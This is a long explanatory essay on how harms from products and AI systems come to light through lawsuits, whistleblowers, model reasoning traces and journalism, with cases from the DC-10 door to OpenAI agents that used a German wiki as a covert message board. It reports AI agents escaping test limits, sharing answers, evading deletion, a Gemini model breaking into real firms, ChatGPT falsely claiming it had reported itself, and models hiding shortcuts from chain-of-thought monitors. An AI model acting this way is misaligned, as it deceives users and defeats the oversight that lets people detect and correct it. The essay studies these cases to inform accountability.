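Some claims never reach court-ordered discovery. OpenAI's standard terms require American consumers to take most disputes to *arbitration*, in which a paid arbitrator decides the case privately. Consumers can opt out within 30 days. Arbitrators usually allow much less discovery than courts, and their files are not public. A Texas mother told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to force her claim into arbitration because her son had accepted its terms at 15.

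Such a clause generally binds only those who agreed to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, for example, had bought nothing from Tesla. Suzanne Adams's estate can make a similar argument, because it claims that another person's conversations led to her death. Many states also let minors cancel contracts.

If the refund assistant cost 100,000 customers $40 each, the total would be $4 million, but nobody would hire a lawyer and an expert to recover $40. A class action could combine the claims, but OpenAI also asks users in its terms to give up the right to join one. When agents break out of a test without injuring anyone, there may be no customer with a claim.

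State attorneys general can sue in such cases because they enforce the law on behalf of the public and have not agreed to anyone's terms of service. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. The states coordinated and used the same outside lawyers, so the complaints share long passages. Florida had sued in June, and two of its ten counts are under product liability law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*.

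The main allegation in the eight new suits is deception. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children, and cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. To prove deception, a state has to compare OpenAI's public statements with the truth, and internal tests and launch decisions may be enough for that. The states may therefore win without showing how training produced the behaviour.

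OpenAI responded that no system is perfect and that it had introduced protections for younger users, Mint reported. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that the allegations have not been proven in court. The states want other remedies besides money. Arkansas has asked its court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*.

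Iowa's suit includes a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. In August, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, had led a coalition of 15 states that demanded an explanation of the attack on Hugging Face. In the coalition's letter, Iowa Attorney General (2026) alleged that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated testing environment" was either secure or isolated.

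The testing count could let Iowa investigate how the agents' behaviour arose in training, which the outside researchers who examined the attack could not ask about. If the count survives a motion to dismiss, Iowa can request OpenAI's training records. If OpenAI objects and Iowa contests the objections, OpenAI will need a judge's agreement to withhold the records. OpenAI could argue that they are irrelevant because a claim about careless testing concerns the barriers around the agents. It could also settle, as Meta did in August 2026 over similar claims from the states, which could end the case before Iowa had seen any training records.

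## Testimony from people inside the company

A lawyer can demand only the records they know to ask for. Someone who had worked on the infusion pump could tell the family that the maker files keypad complaints under "user entry error", and that one of its engineers once got 55 on a test bench. The family would then know which records to demand, and would have evidence that the maker knew of the defect. The same person might add that managers cancelled a test of long key presses to meet a launch date, so the company's files would contain no results from it.

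The effect of such a disclosure depends on who receives it. An internal warning reaches the people who can fix the pump fastest, but they may have the most to lose by admitting the defect, and the nurse never hears about it. A regulator who receives a confidential report can order tests or a recall, but may say nothing publicly for years. Public testimony can help the person who took the blame, as it did when Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, described faults in the Post Office's Horizon accounting system. It also puts the insider at the greatest risk of dismissal or a lawsuit.

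### The DC-10 cargo door

On 12 June 1972 the rear cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, minutes after it left Detroit. Air rushed out of the cargo hold, and the higher pressure in the cabin above broke part of the floor. The tail's control cables ran through that floor, and some snapped. The captain, who had practised steering with the engines in a simulator, landed the plane with all 67 people on board alive.

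A baggage loader in Detroit was an obvious person to blame because he had forced an aircraft's door handle shut, but the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) also identified a design flaw that let the door look closed when its latches had not engaged. The aircraft's maker, McDonnell Douglas, claimed that the failure was an isolated incident, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Tale of Two DC-10s*.

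Dan Applegate was director of product engineering at Convair, a division of General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas's subcontractor for the doors. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009) summarises a memorandum he sent his superior on 27 June. He pointed out that a door had already blown off during a ground test in 1970, and he dismissed McDonnell Douglas's planned repairs as "Bandaid fixes". He argued that the cabin floor needed vents to equalise the pressure, because even with a perfect door, a bomb or a collision could empty the hold of air. He expected cargo doors to come open at some point in the next 20 years or more, and wrote, "I would expect this to usually result in the loss of the aircraft."

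Convair's managers did not pass the warning on. Design News reports that they assumed McDonnell Douglas already knew. *DC-10 Case*, an encyclopedia article, gives a financial reason. Convair's contract required it to object to the design during development or pay for any changes it asked for later, so the company might have had to pay if its managers had acted on Applegate's warning.

Outsiders already knew much of what he knew. Nine days after the memorandum, the NTSB asked the FAA to require a better lock and some protection for the floor, in *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972). FAA staff drafted an *airworthiness directive*, an order that airlines must obey, but the head of the agency made a "gentleman's agreement" with McDonnell Douglas to drop it. The company instead sent airlines *service bulletins*, which the FAA did not make compulsory. *DC-10 Case* links the agreement to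 the FAA's duty to promote the aviation industry as well as regulate it, since a public directive would have helped McDonnell Douglas's rival, Lockheed.

On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door shortly after leaving Paris. Its cabin was full, so its floor carried more weight than the floor in the Windsor accident. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control of the tail, and all 346 people on board died.

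McDonnell Douglas tried to blame the baggage handler who had closed the door, according to *Faulty door dooms plane* (2009), a short History.com account. Baggage handlers then boycotted the DC-10 until the company apologised. The handler said the door handle had moved without much resistance. The repairs after Windsor had added a one-inch window, about 15 feet above the ground, for checking that the lock pins were in place. Nobody had taught him to use it, and he could not read the instructions beside it.

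The French inquiry's tests supported his account. According to the FAA, they confirmed that a person could lower the handle without unusual force while the latches were only partly engaged. The inquiry named the door mechanism, and the design that let it appear locked, as the underlying factor. It listed the missed check through the window as one of several contributing circumstances and acknowledged that the window was too small.

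The absence of a support plate that should have stopped anyone from forcing the handle also contributed. Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* reports that three inspectors had signed records stating that McDonnell Douglas had modified the door. The president of the company's Douglas division conceded that the company had not modified it, and said, "We do not yet have an explanation."

Applegate's memorandum came out in lawsuits about a year after the crash. By then, the Windsor accident, the wreckage and two days of congressional hearings had already exposed the defect in the latch. The memorandum showed that an engineer close to the design had predicted such a crash and that his employer had kept the prediction to itself, which mattered a great deal to families seeking damages. Applegate dealt with the lawyers when he had to but made no public comment.

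### The F-22 and its oxygen supply

On 16 November 2010 Captain Jeff Haney died when his F-22 fighter crashed in Alaska. An overheating warning had shut off the airflow that his oxygen system needed. In December 2011 an Air Force accident board concluded that he had caused the crash by concentrating on restoring his oxygen and failing to notice in time that he was diving. The board discounted lack of oxygen as a contributing factor, according to AVweb's *DoD IG Finds F-22 Crash Report Lacking*.

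Other F-22 pilots had been reporting dizziness and confusion in flight. On 6 May 2012 two serving pilots from the Virginia Air National Guard, Major Jeremy Gordon and Captain Josh Wilson, said on the CBS programme 60 Minutes that they had stopped flying the aircraft because they considered it unsafe. Adam Kinzinger, a congressman and Guard pilot, had helped them get whistleblower protection. Nine days after the broadcast, the defence secretary ordered F-22s to stay within reach of an airfield and told the Air Force to speed up work on a backup oxygen system.

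The Defense Department's inspector general published a severe criticism of the accident report in February 2013. *Assessment of the USAF Aircraft Accident Investigation Board (AIB) Report* (2013) states that the reviewers began on their own initiative in January 2012, more than three months before the pilots' broadcast, so the broadcast did not prompt the review. The reviewers also excluded any information produced after the Air Force released its report. *Time* magazine could not recall an earlier case in which the inspector general had scrutinised a crash report.

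Air Force rules required "clear and convincing" evidence for the cause, meaning evidence that made the conclusion highly probable. The reviewers, who included a fighter pilot, two physiologists and a retired NTSB investigator, found that the report fell short of this:

- The board claimed that Haney had been disoriented without realising it, which the reviewers thought could happen only to someone actively flying the aircraft. Yet it had also found that he made no deliberate control movements for 39 seconds.
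- It had not adequately supported its finding about the position of his oxygen mask, which affected several of its other conclusions.
- It had dismissed lack of oxygen and sudden incapacitation without detailed analysis.
- Of the 109 references in its summary of the facts, 60 were wrong or did not lead to the information cited.

The DoD Inspector General did not find that lack of oxygen had caused the crash. The Air Force accepted that the board's report could have been clearer but stood by its conclusion, citing a task force that had examined additional information. FlightGlobal reports that the Air Force reconvened the board solely to rewrite the report for clarity and refused to reopen the investigation. Haney's widow had sued Lockheed Martin and other contractors, alleging that they knowingly supplied a defective aircraft. The parties settled in August 2012 on undisclosed terms, according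 to ABC News' *DoD* (2013).

### Why a warning succeeds or fails

Applegate had excellent evidence. He could cite a test and explain each step from an open door to a lost aircraft. He wrote this down before anyone died, so nobody could dismiss his prediction as hindsight. But his warning went no further than managers who had a financial reason not to act on it. Sending it to the FAA might not have been enough either, because the agency's head already had the NTSB's recommendations and his own staff's draft directive.

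The F-22 pilots had less technical evidence. They could not explain the breathing problems, and they described their own flights rather than Haney's. But they had a better audience, including a supportive congressman and millions of viewers, and they got new limits on flying within days. Legal protection probably helped too, since a serving officer who refuses to fly can lose his career.

Neither disclosure did much for the person who had been blamed. The pilots' testimony helped make the aircraft safer, but the finding against Haney stood. Applegate's memorandum surfaced after better evidence had already cleared the baggage handler of being the main cause. An insider who wants to help someone who has been blamed needs to supply evidence about that person's accident, such as the model version involved or an earlier complaint with the same details. If the insider only warns that the product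 is dangerous, the maker can reply that this case was different.

### Legal protection for AI staff

Employees of AI companies now have some protection in California and the European Union. A bill in Congress would extend protection across the United States.

| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company |
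| EU whistleblower law, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | A breach of the AI Act | The company or public authorities, and in some cases the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US federal bill) | Employees and contractors | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, Congress, or people inside the company |

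SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern and brief their officers and directors on the reports every quarter. A similar rule at Convair would have taken Applegate's memorandum beyond his immediate superiors, but not outside the company.

Suppose an engineer discovers that a chatbot's training rewards it for agreeing with distressed users. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A chatbot that harms people one at a time would not normally qualify. An engineer outside the safety teams also might not count as a protected employee under SB 53. California has a general law protecting employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but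 it helps little if the engineer cannot name a law the company has broken.

The EU's rules cover more people, and its AI Office has run a secure channel for anonymous reports since November 2025. Whistleblowers can go public if they have already reported a breach and the authorities fail to act in time, or if the public is in imminent danger. But the breach must concern the AI Act, and national courts in Europe may offer little practical help to someone fired in San Francisco.

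The federal bill would suit this engineer best, because it does not require the danger to be catastrophic. It would also stop employers from using arbitration clauses to keep retaliation claims out of court. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. Like the bills to create an investigation board, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

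Secrecy agreements can keep people from speaking even when the law would protect them. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI apologised and released former staff from them.

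In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies called for a right to warn the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Ordinary confidentiality agreements still cover training methods and test results, which someone would need to disclose to show how an objective arose. A company generally cannot enforce such an agreement to stop an employee from reporting a crime to the authorities, but an employee who is unsure whether a defect breaks any law may decide not to risk reporting it.

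### What AI staff have disclosed

Several people who left AI companies in 2025 and 2026 gave general warnings. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in his letter that "the world is in peril". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would give the company a reason to manipulate users. In their announcements, neither identified a harmful objective in a particular model, though Hitzig came closer by describing a commercial incentive that could shape future training.

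In May 2025 ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of delusions, that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, obtained the full transcript from Brooks and ran an automated classifier on a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages. More than 85% of them showed unwavering agreement with Brooks. When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI, and it assured him it had. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no ability to do this.

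That false assurance closely resembles the refund assistant's. It is also good evidence in Brooks's favour, because it shows how persistently the system encouraged a belief that people might otherwise attribute entirely to him. But Adler worked from a user's records, as any outsider could have, and a transcript cannot show which part of training produced the behaviour.

The most specific insider accounts concern the GPT-4o update of April 2025. For an investigation published in November 2025, *The New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some said the company had compared several candidate versions of the update, and that users of the chosen one were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found that version too flattering, but had been overruled.

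These employees revealed that a measure of repeat use had counted in the flattering version's favour, which OpenAI's published explanations had not made clear. That strengthens the case that the company's choices favoured flattery. It is weaker evidence about the model's objective, because choosing the most popular of several finished versions is different from rewarding flattery during training. OpenAI had already acknowledged the sycophancy six months earlier, so the employees added detail to an existing admission.

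An OpenAI researcher said that training had taught agents to collaborate, but the Hugging Face investigators were not allowed to follow up on that statement. A state attorney general with a subpoena could question the researcher about it under oath.

### What staff can know about an objective

Applegate could trace the danger on a drawing. If the latch failed, the door would open, and the loss of pressure could collapse the floor and damage the control cables running through it. A model's weights provide no such drawing. Perhaps nobody in the laboratory knows what the model has learned to pursue, in which case no employee could disclose it, however strong the legal protection.

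But staff often see the symptoms. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers described a training run in which a coding model had learned to pass tests without doing the work, for example by ending a program before the tests could run. The OpenAI team also saw an agent using a message board before the attack on Hugging Face, and some testers thought GPT-4o felt slightly off. In each case an employee could have told an outsider what happened, when, and what the company did about it.

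Staff may also understand the general cause of a defect before it appears in a particular model. In October 2023, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic showed that people sometimes prefer a convincing, flattering answer to a correct one, and that reward models trained on people's preferences sometimes score the flattering answer higher too. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update 18 months later, so it is hard to argue that no developer could have foreseen the problem.

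Applegate knew that a door could look locked when it wasn't and that the floor would collapse if one opened in flight, though he did not know which door would fail or when. Someone working on the airline's refund assistant could give a comparable warning: the assistant is trained on customer ratings, which rise when it says a refund is complete, and no test checks whether the money arrived. A regulator could reasonably demand a new test because of that warning, without proof of what the assistant was pursuing. Investigators would also learn from it which reward to leave out if they retrained the assistant.

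The evidence of a defect may be divided among employees who never discuss it with each other. One chooses the reward, another reads the complaints and a third runs the tests. It may be that none of them realises there is a defect, and each could honestly testify that they had seen nothing alarming. If nobody had tested for the behaviour, even interviewing everyone would not reveal it.

### A model's own reasoning as evidence

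Unlike a cargo door, an AI system produces text about what it is doing. In OpenAI's coding experiment, an automated monitor that read the model's chain of thought caught about 95% of the cheating, compared with about 60% for one that saw only the model's actions. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents' written reasoning was the best evidence that they had recognised the limits of their task.

A chain of thought that shows no wrongdoing is much less informative than one that does. In 2025 Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow a hint, it mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. The researchers then trained models in settings where a shortcut earned a high score for a wrong answer. The models took the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in most of these settings they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

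Even an admission rate of 2% could be useful to an investigator with enough transcripts. If each case were independent, 100 transcripts would have about an 87% chance of containing at least one admission, while a blamed user's single conversation would have a 2% chance. Both chances would be lower if the developer had penalised such admissions in training.

Investigators can also ask the model about itself. In an experiment published in January 2025, researchers trained a model on examples of risky choices that never used the word "risk" or anything like it. When asked, the model described itself as inclined to take risks. A model can therefore report a tendency it got from training without having been taught to describe it. But a model's denial is weak evidence, because the model in Anthropic's auditing experiment had learned to conceal its planted objective when questioned.

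In December 2025, OpenAI described a version of GPT-5 trained to write a "confession" after each answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions. OpenAI rewarded the confession only for honesty, so admitting a violation did not lower the score for the answer. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke the rules without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is encouraging, but a model can confess only to violations it recognises. For example, a chatbot that has learned to treat flattery as good service might truthfully report that it had followed every instruction.

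It is safest to treat such statements as leads to test, as the physicist at Tyler did with the Therac-25 operator's memory of what she had typed. If the refund assistant's reasoning includes "saying it is done will get a better rating", an investigator can tell the assistant that nobody will rate the conversation and see whether the false promises stop. A blamed customer will have difficulty getting the reasoning, because developers often show users only a summary of it, or nothing, and keep the full text on their own computers. An employee may be the only person who knows that the full text contradicts the company's account.

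## Investigative journalism and outside researchers

An employee who knows that a company's account is false may have nobody to tell except a reporter. Reporters also hear from people the company has blamed, who may each believe they are the only one. Many sub-postmasters believed this before *Computer Weekly* wrote about Horizon. Publishing a few cases prompts more people to come forward, and a regulator or maker that ignored scattered complaints then has to answer in public.

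Publicity can also create a false pattern, because people who hear about a defect start to blame it for their own accidents. Two American television reports about cars, one largely right and one largely wrong, began with very similar evidence.

### Firestone tyres

On 7 February 2000, the Houston television station KHOU broadcast a report about Firestone tyres that had lost their tread at speed, mostly on Ford Explorers, which then often rolled over. Three days later, Firestone wrote to the station and accused it of falsehoods. The company had been blaming such failures on owners who drove with too little air in their tyres or maintained them badly.

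NHTSA, the car safety regulator, had received 46 reports about these tyres in nine years, according to its head, Sue Bailey, who testified to Congress that September. State Farm, an insurer, had sent it 21 cases in 1998, but officials did not think the reports justified an investigation when millions of the tyres were in use. After the broadcast, more drivers and lawyers came forward, and NHTSA opened a formal investigation on 2 May. Bailey gave Congress these running totals:

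| Date in 2000 | Complaints | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May | 90 | 4 |
| 1 August | 193 | 21 |
| 9 August | More than 300 | 46 |
| 31 August | 1,400 | 88 |

Firestone announced a recall of 14.4 million tyres on 9 August, six months after the broadcast. About 6.5 million were still on the road.

Complaints about the tyres had risen thirtyfold by the end of August, but many of the new ones concerned old accidents. To tell whether failures are becoming more common, an investigator has to count them by the date of the accident rather than the date of the report.

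A comparison between brands was better evidence against Firestone's explanation. Ford reported that Explorers with Goodyear tyres had hardly any failures of this kind. If careless owners were the cause, those tyres should have failed often too. In October 2001 NHTSA concluded that the design of the Firestone tyres made them prone to losing their tread. Firestone disputed this but agreed to recall about 3.5 million more tyres.

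*The New York Times* reported in 2001 that a group of injury lawyers had noticed the pattern in 1996 and kept it from NHTSA. They feared that an investigation that found nothing would damage their clients' cases, a concern KHOU did not have.

### The Audi 5000

On 23 November 1986 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* blamed the Audi 5000 for accidents in which the car had suddenly accelerated, although the drivers said they were pressing the brake. It interviewed a mother whose car had killed her six-year-old son, and showed an Audi's accelerator pedal moving down by itself. The programme did not show that an expert working for people suing Audi had drilled a hole in the transmission and applied pressure from outside.

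In 1989, NHTSA published a study of sudden acceleration in ten car models. The brakes could hold a stationary car even with the engine at full power. A driver's account could be right only if the throttle had opened and the brakes had failed at the same moment, and both faults had then disappeared without trace. The engineers found nothing that could cause this, and concluded that most of the drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake. A driver who does that will sincerely report that the car went faster the harder they braked.

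The finding of operator error has held up well, but it did not entirely clear the design. NHTSA's engineers thought a fault in the Audi's idle control could cause a brief surge and startle the driver, and that the position of the pedals might make it easier to hit the wrong one. Audi had already begun fitting a lock that kept the car in park until the driver pressed the brake. Its American sales fell from 74,000 in 1985 to about 12,000 a year by 1991.

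Both broadcasts had sincere witnesses and a growing number of similar complaints. But investigators could examine the failed tyres and compare them with another brand, whereas the Audi demonstration depended on a fault that the expert had supplied. Before relying on a demonstration, a reader should ask:

- What did the demonstrator do to cause the failure, and could that happen in ordinary use?
- How many attempts did it take, and what happened in the others?
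- What trace would the fault leave, and has anyone looked for it in a real accident?
- Who chose and paid the expert?

The same questions apply to a screenshot of a chatbot's alarming answer, which may leave out the instructions that produced it. In February 2024 OpenAI told a court that someone working for *The New York Times* had needed tens of thousands of attempts to make ChatGPT reproduce the newspaper's articles. Even if OpenAI was right, the result would still show that the model could reproduce them, but it would be weak evidence of how often ordinary users would see one.

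### Gemini and three real companies

On 18 September 2026 Google confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that one of its Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular, an Israeli security firm, had been testing the model's hacking skills. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the newspaper's report. The model's target was an invented company that shared its name with a real one, and Irregular said it had unintentionally left internet access open. In one run the model guessed a password and entered the real company's service. In two others it used login details it had found in public online repositories.

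Irregular told Google about the break-ins at the end of July. Google said nothing publicly until the *Journal* asked about them some seven weeks later. Google argued that the break-ins had caused no harm and that the model had stopped each time it identified a system as real. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google for that reason did not count the incidents as misalignment, the industry's term for a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend. "In this case, the model acted appropriately," said Heather Adkins, Google's vice president for security engineering. Jack Cable, who runs an AI security company, replied that models were exceeding their limits and carrying out actual cyberattacks.

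Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, took a view closer to Google's, writing that the details "point to human error". Human error explains well how the model reached the internet. It also fits the first break-in, because the model had been told to attack a company of that name. It fits the other two less well, because Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* describes the login details as belonging to other companies, so the shared name does not explain why the model used them. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Adkins as saying that the model took these sites to be part of the test, a claim that only someone with the model's logs could check.

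The coverage also showed that Irregular had been involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so the four companies' cases are not independent. But Anews reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 continued after inferring that its target might be real, while Gemini stopped. Training might explain that difference if the two models faced similar situations, but each developer was describing its own model, and no outsider has published a comparison of the logs.

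The *Journal* exposed an event and a company's decision not to disclose it, but not a defect in an AI's objective. The decision mattered because Google had been one of the only AI laboratories with no such lapse on record (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*), so anyone comparing the laboratories in August would have drawn a false conclusion about Google.

### The agents on a German wiki

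In late August 2026, a small group of researchers searched for traces of AI agents that had strayed outside their tests. They found about 18,000 posts on public wikis, most of them on DSE Wiki, a German-language site for programmers that people had edited only 20 times in the previous ten years. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published the posts and their analysis on collusion.wiki on 4 September, under the title *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

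The agents' task was to answer questions, usually five each, by looking up facts on the web. Each agent had plenty of time for the first question, then a long break, and then very little time for each of the rest, 65 seconds in one example. The agents could read the internet but were not supposed to write to it. They discovered that on this wiki a request to read a page could also change the page, and they used the site to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

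The researchers reconstructed this sequence from the wiki's records:

1. On 24 May agents made their first successful edit, and began posting lists of useful links.
2. On 16 June activity jumped, and agents began writing to one another directly.
3. On 19 June an agent noticed that the site's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. It made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ so that the page would last longer.
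4. On 21 June visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI appeared. The agents stopped the next day, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July.
5. On 26 June visitors came from 33 OpenAI-linked addresses.

The attack on Hugging Face began about two weeks later. The reports that OpenAI and the outside investigators published on 26 August did not explicitly mention the wiki.

#### Linking the agents to OpenAI

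Eastern Eye's *What happens when AI agents learn to hide from humans?* reports that about half of the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher". Much of the traffic came through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Neither is strong evidence, since anyone can choose an account name and Azure has many customers. The visits from OpenAI's addresses, followed within a day by silence, were better evidence.

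OpenAI first said it could not respond properly because the researchers had not shown it their report. On 5 September it confirmed the agents were its own. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI said it had considered the incident "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared". The company had therefore known about and assessed the incident before the researchers published, but it did not say when it found out.

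Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks and had been pressured to keep quiet. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, calls the silence a cover-up, partly because OpenAI had left the wiki out of its answers to a congressional letter on 31 August. If the letter's question was as clear as he claims, that omission is harder to defend than silence towards the press.

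Von Arx went further and doubted that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki. This is hard to test. OpenAI's staff could already have acted on what they knew, and it isn't obvious that public knowledge would have changed their plans within two weeks.

#### What the wiki reveals about the agents' objective

The finding clearly exposed an event and, with Reuters' reporting, a decision not to disclose it. It also came closer than the Gemini case to exposing a defect in the agents' objective. Nobody had asked these agents to hack anything, so their task cannot explain their behaviour, as it might in a cybersecurity test. They shared answers to questions that each was supposed to work out alone, which looks like reward hacking. The researchers believe these agents were a different group from those that attacked Hugging Face. If so, two groups with different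 tasks both built message boards and used them to cheat, which makes the models' training a more likely common cause.

The two groups may not have been fully independent, however. Mowshowitz thinks the wiki explains the origin of a "zz" prefix already known from the later events. If so, a habit somehow passed from one group to the other.

The researchers could read only what the agents wrote on the wiki, not their chains of thought, and could not tell whether the agents were being trained or tested. If the agents were being trained and copied answers earned full marks, the training would have strengthened the habit of copying. If they were being tested, they must already have had the habit. By calling the behaviour "misalignment", OpenAI accepted that it was unintended, but the term does not identify the training that produced it.

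The researchers published the posts, so anyone can check their work. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, turned the posts into a searchable database the same day and drew up his own timeline. He also asked how the agents came to choose that particular wiki, which the posts don't show.

#### OpenAI's later disclosures

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on its models' behaviour. In one case from October 2025, a model being tested on citing public data could not find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting site and tried to cite that file as its source. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, the framework has staff report such behaviour to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate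 further. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still controls what the public learns.

By 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, without internet access. In November it brought in four outside groups under rules that cover the scope of their work, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the groups as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

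### ChatGPT and delusions

In the spring of 2025, reporters at *The New York Times* began receiving strange messages from people who believed ChatGPT had revealed hidden truths to them. Some said the chatbot had told them to alert the press. One of the reporters, Kashmir Hill, followed up and published several of the senders' stories on 13 June. OpenAI's leaders had been getting similar emails since March.

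On 8 August the *Times* published an analysis of Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, which lasted about 300 hours over 21 days. Brooks asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether his mathematical discovery was real, and it reassured him. This is strong evidence against blaming him for failing to question it.

The reporters then tried a version of the substitution test by giving Claude and Gemini parts of the conversation to continue. Both responded much as ChatGPT had. But when Brooks had described his theory to Gemini in a new conversation, it told him the chance that the theory was true was close to zero. The comparison suggests that a long, excited exchange can lead several companies' models to agree with the user, perhaps because the companies train them in similar ways.

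The *Times* published its largest investigation on 23 November. Its reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The article also included the employees' accounts of how OpenAI chose the flattering version of GPT-4o in April.

The *Times* exposed harm to particular people and a company decision. It did not establish that ChatGPT caused each crisis, and some of these people might have become ill anyway. By showing that the harm reached well beyond one bad update, the newspaper strengthened the case for a defect in the model's objective, but it had no access to the training that might have explained why. The newspaper was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time, which is a reason to look for the underlying transcripts and named sources.

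### Evidence that outsiders cannot reach

Fifty cases are a tiny part of what OpenAI can see. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT harmed them, and only someone who could read the conversations could find out whether it did.

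OpenAI has described a search that uses AI models to find past conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and to judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Reporters cannot run this search. It might also miss many of the people the *Times* wrote about, because someone who thinks they have made a great discovery may be in a very good mood.

Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to investigate. The wiki agents left public traces only because they got around a restriction. Cutting off internet access during training makes such incidents less likely, but it also prevents the kind of trace the researchers found. Outsiders' catalogues will then depend even more on what companies choose to publish. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* took 21 of its cases from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Its compilers could not rule out much worse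 incidents that companies had kept to themselves or failed to notice.

A crash leaves wreckage, and a lawyer can keep a failed tyre for years. The wiki's administrator, however, deleted many of the agents' pages without knowing what they were. The researchers rebuilt most of them from the site's edit history, which kept only edits longer than 64 characters. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher quoted by Nolan, compared the Hugging Face inquiry to a crash investigation that starts after someone has destroyed the wreckage.

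Reporters often rely on leaks instead, and promise their sources anonymity. Readers then cannot judge how much a source saw or what the source stood to gain. When several outlets carry the same leak, they may seem to confirm it independently even though they all depend on one report. Repetition can also add errors, as when a Hindustan Times headline called the three companies that Gemini entered "AI companies", a detail missing from the other accounts.

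Even a well-preserved trace may not identify the developer. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. Transluce, an AI research laboratory, reported the same day that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. It also found activity aimed at other federal and state sites that was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI", according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. A developer could search its own logs to find out whether its agents were responsible, but one that has not come forward has little reason to do so.

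### Thousands of people testing the same model

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can test it more easily than they could test an Audi's transmission, which few people could take apart. Anyone with an account can question a chatbot and publish the result, and others can try the same prompt within minutes. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, without a journalist's help.

A large group of users is more likely than a single reporter to encounter a rare failure. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 conversations, a reporter who runs 100 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing one. Among 5,000 people who each have 20 conversations a week, about ten will see one every week.

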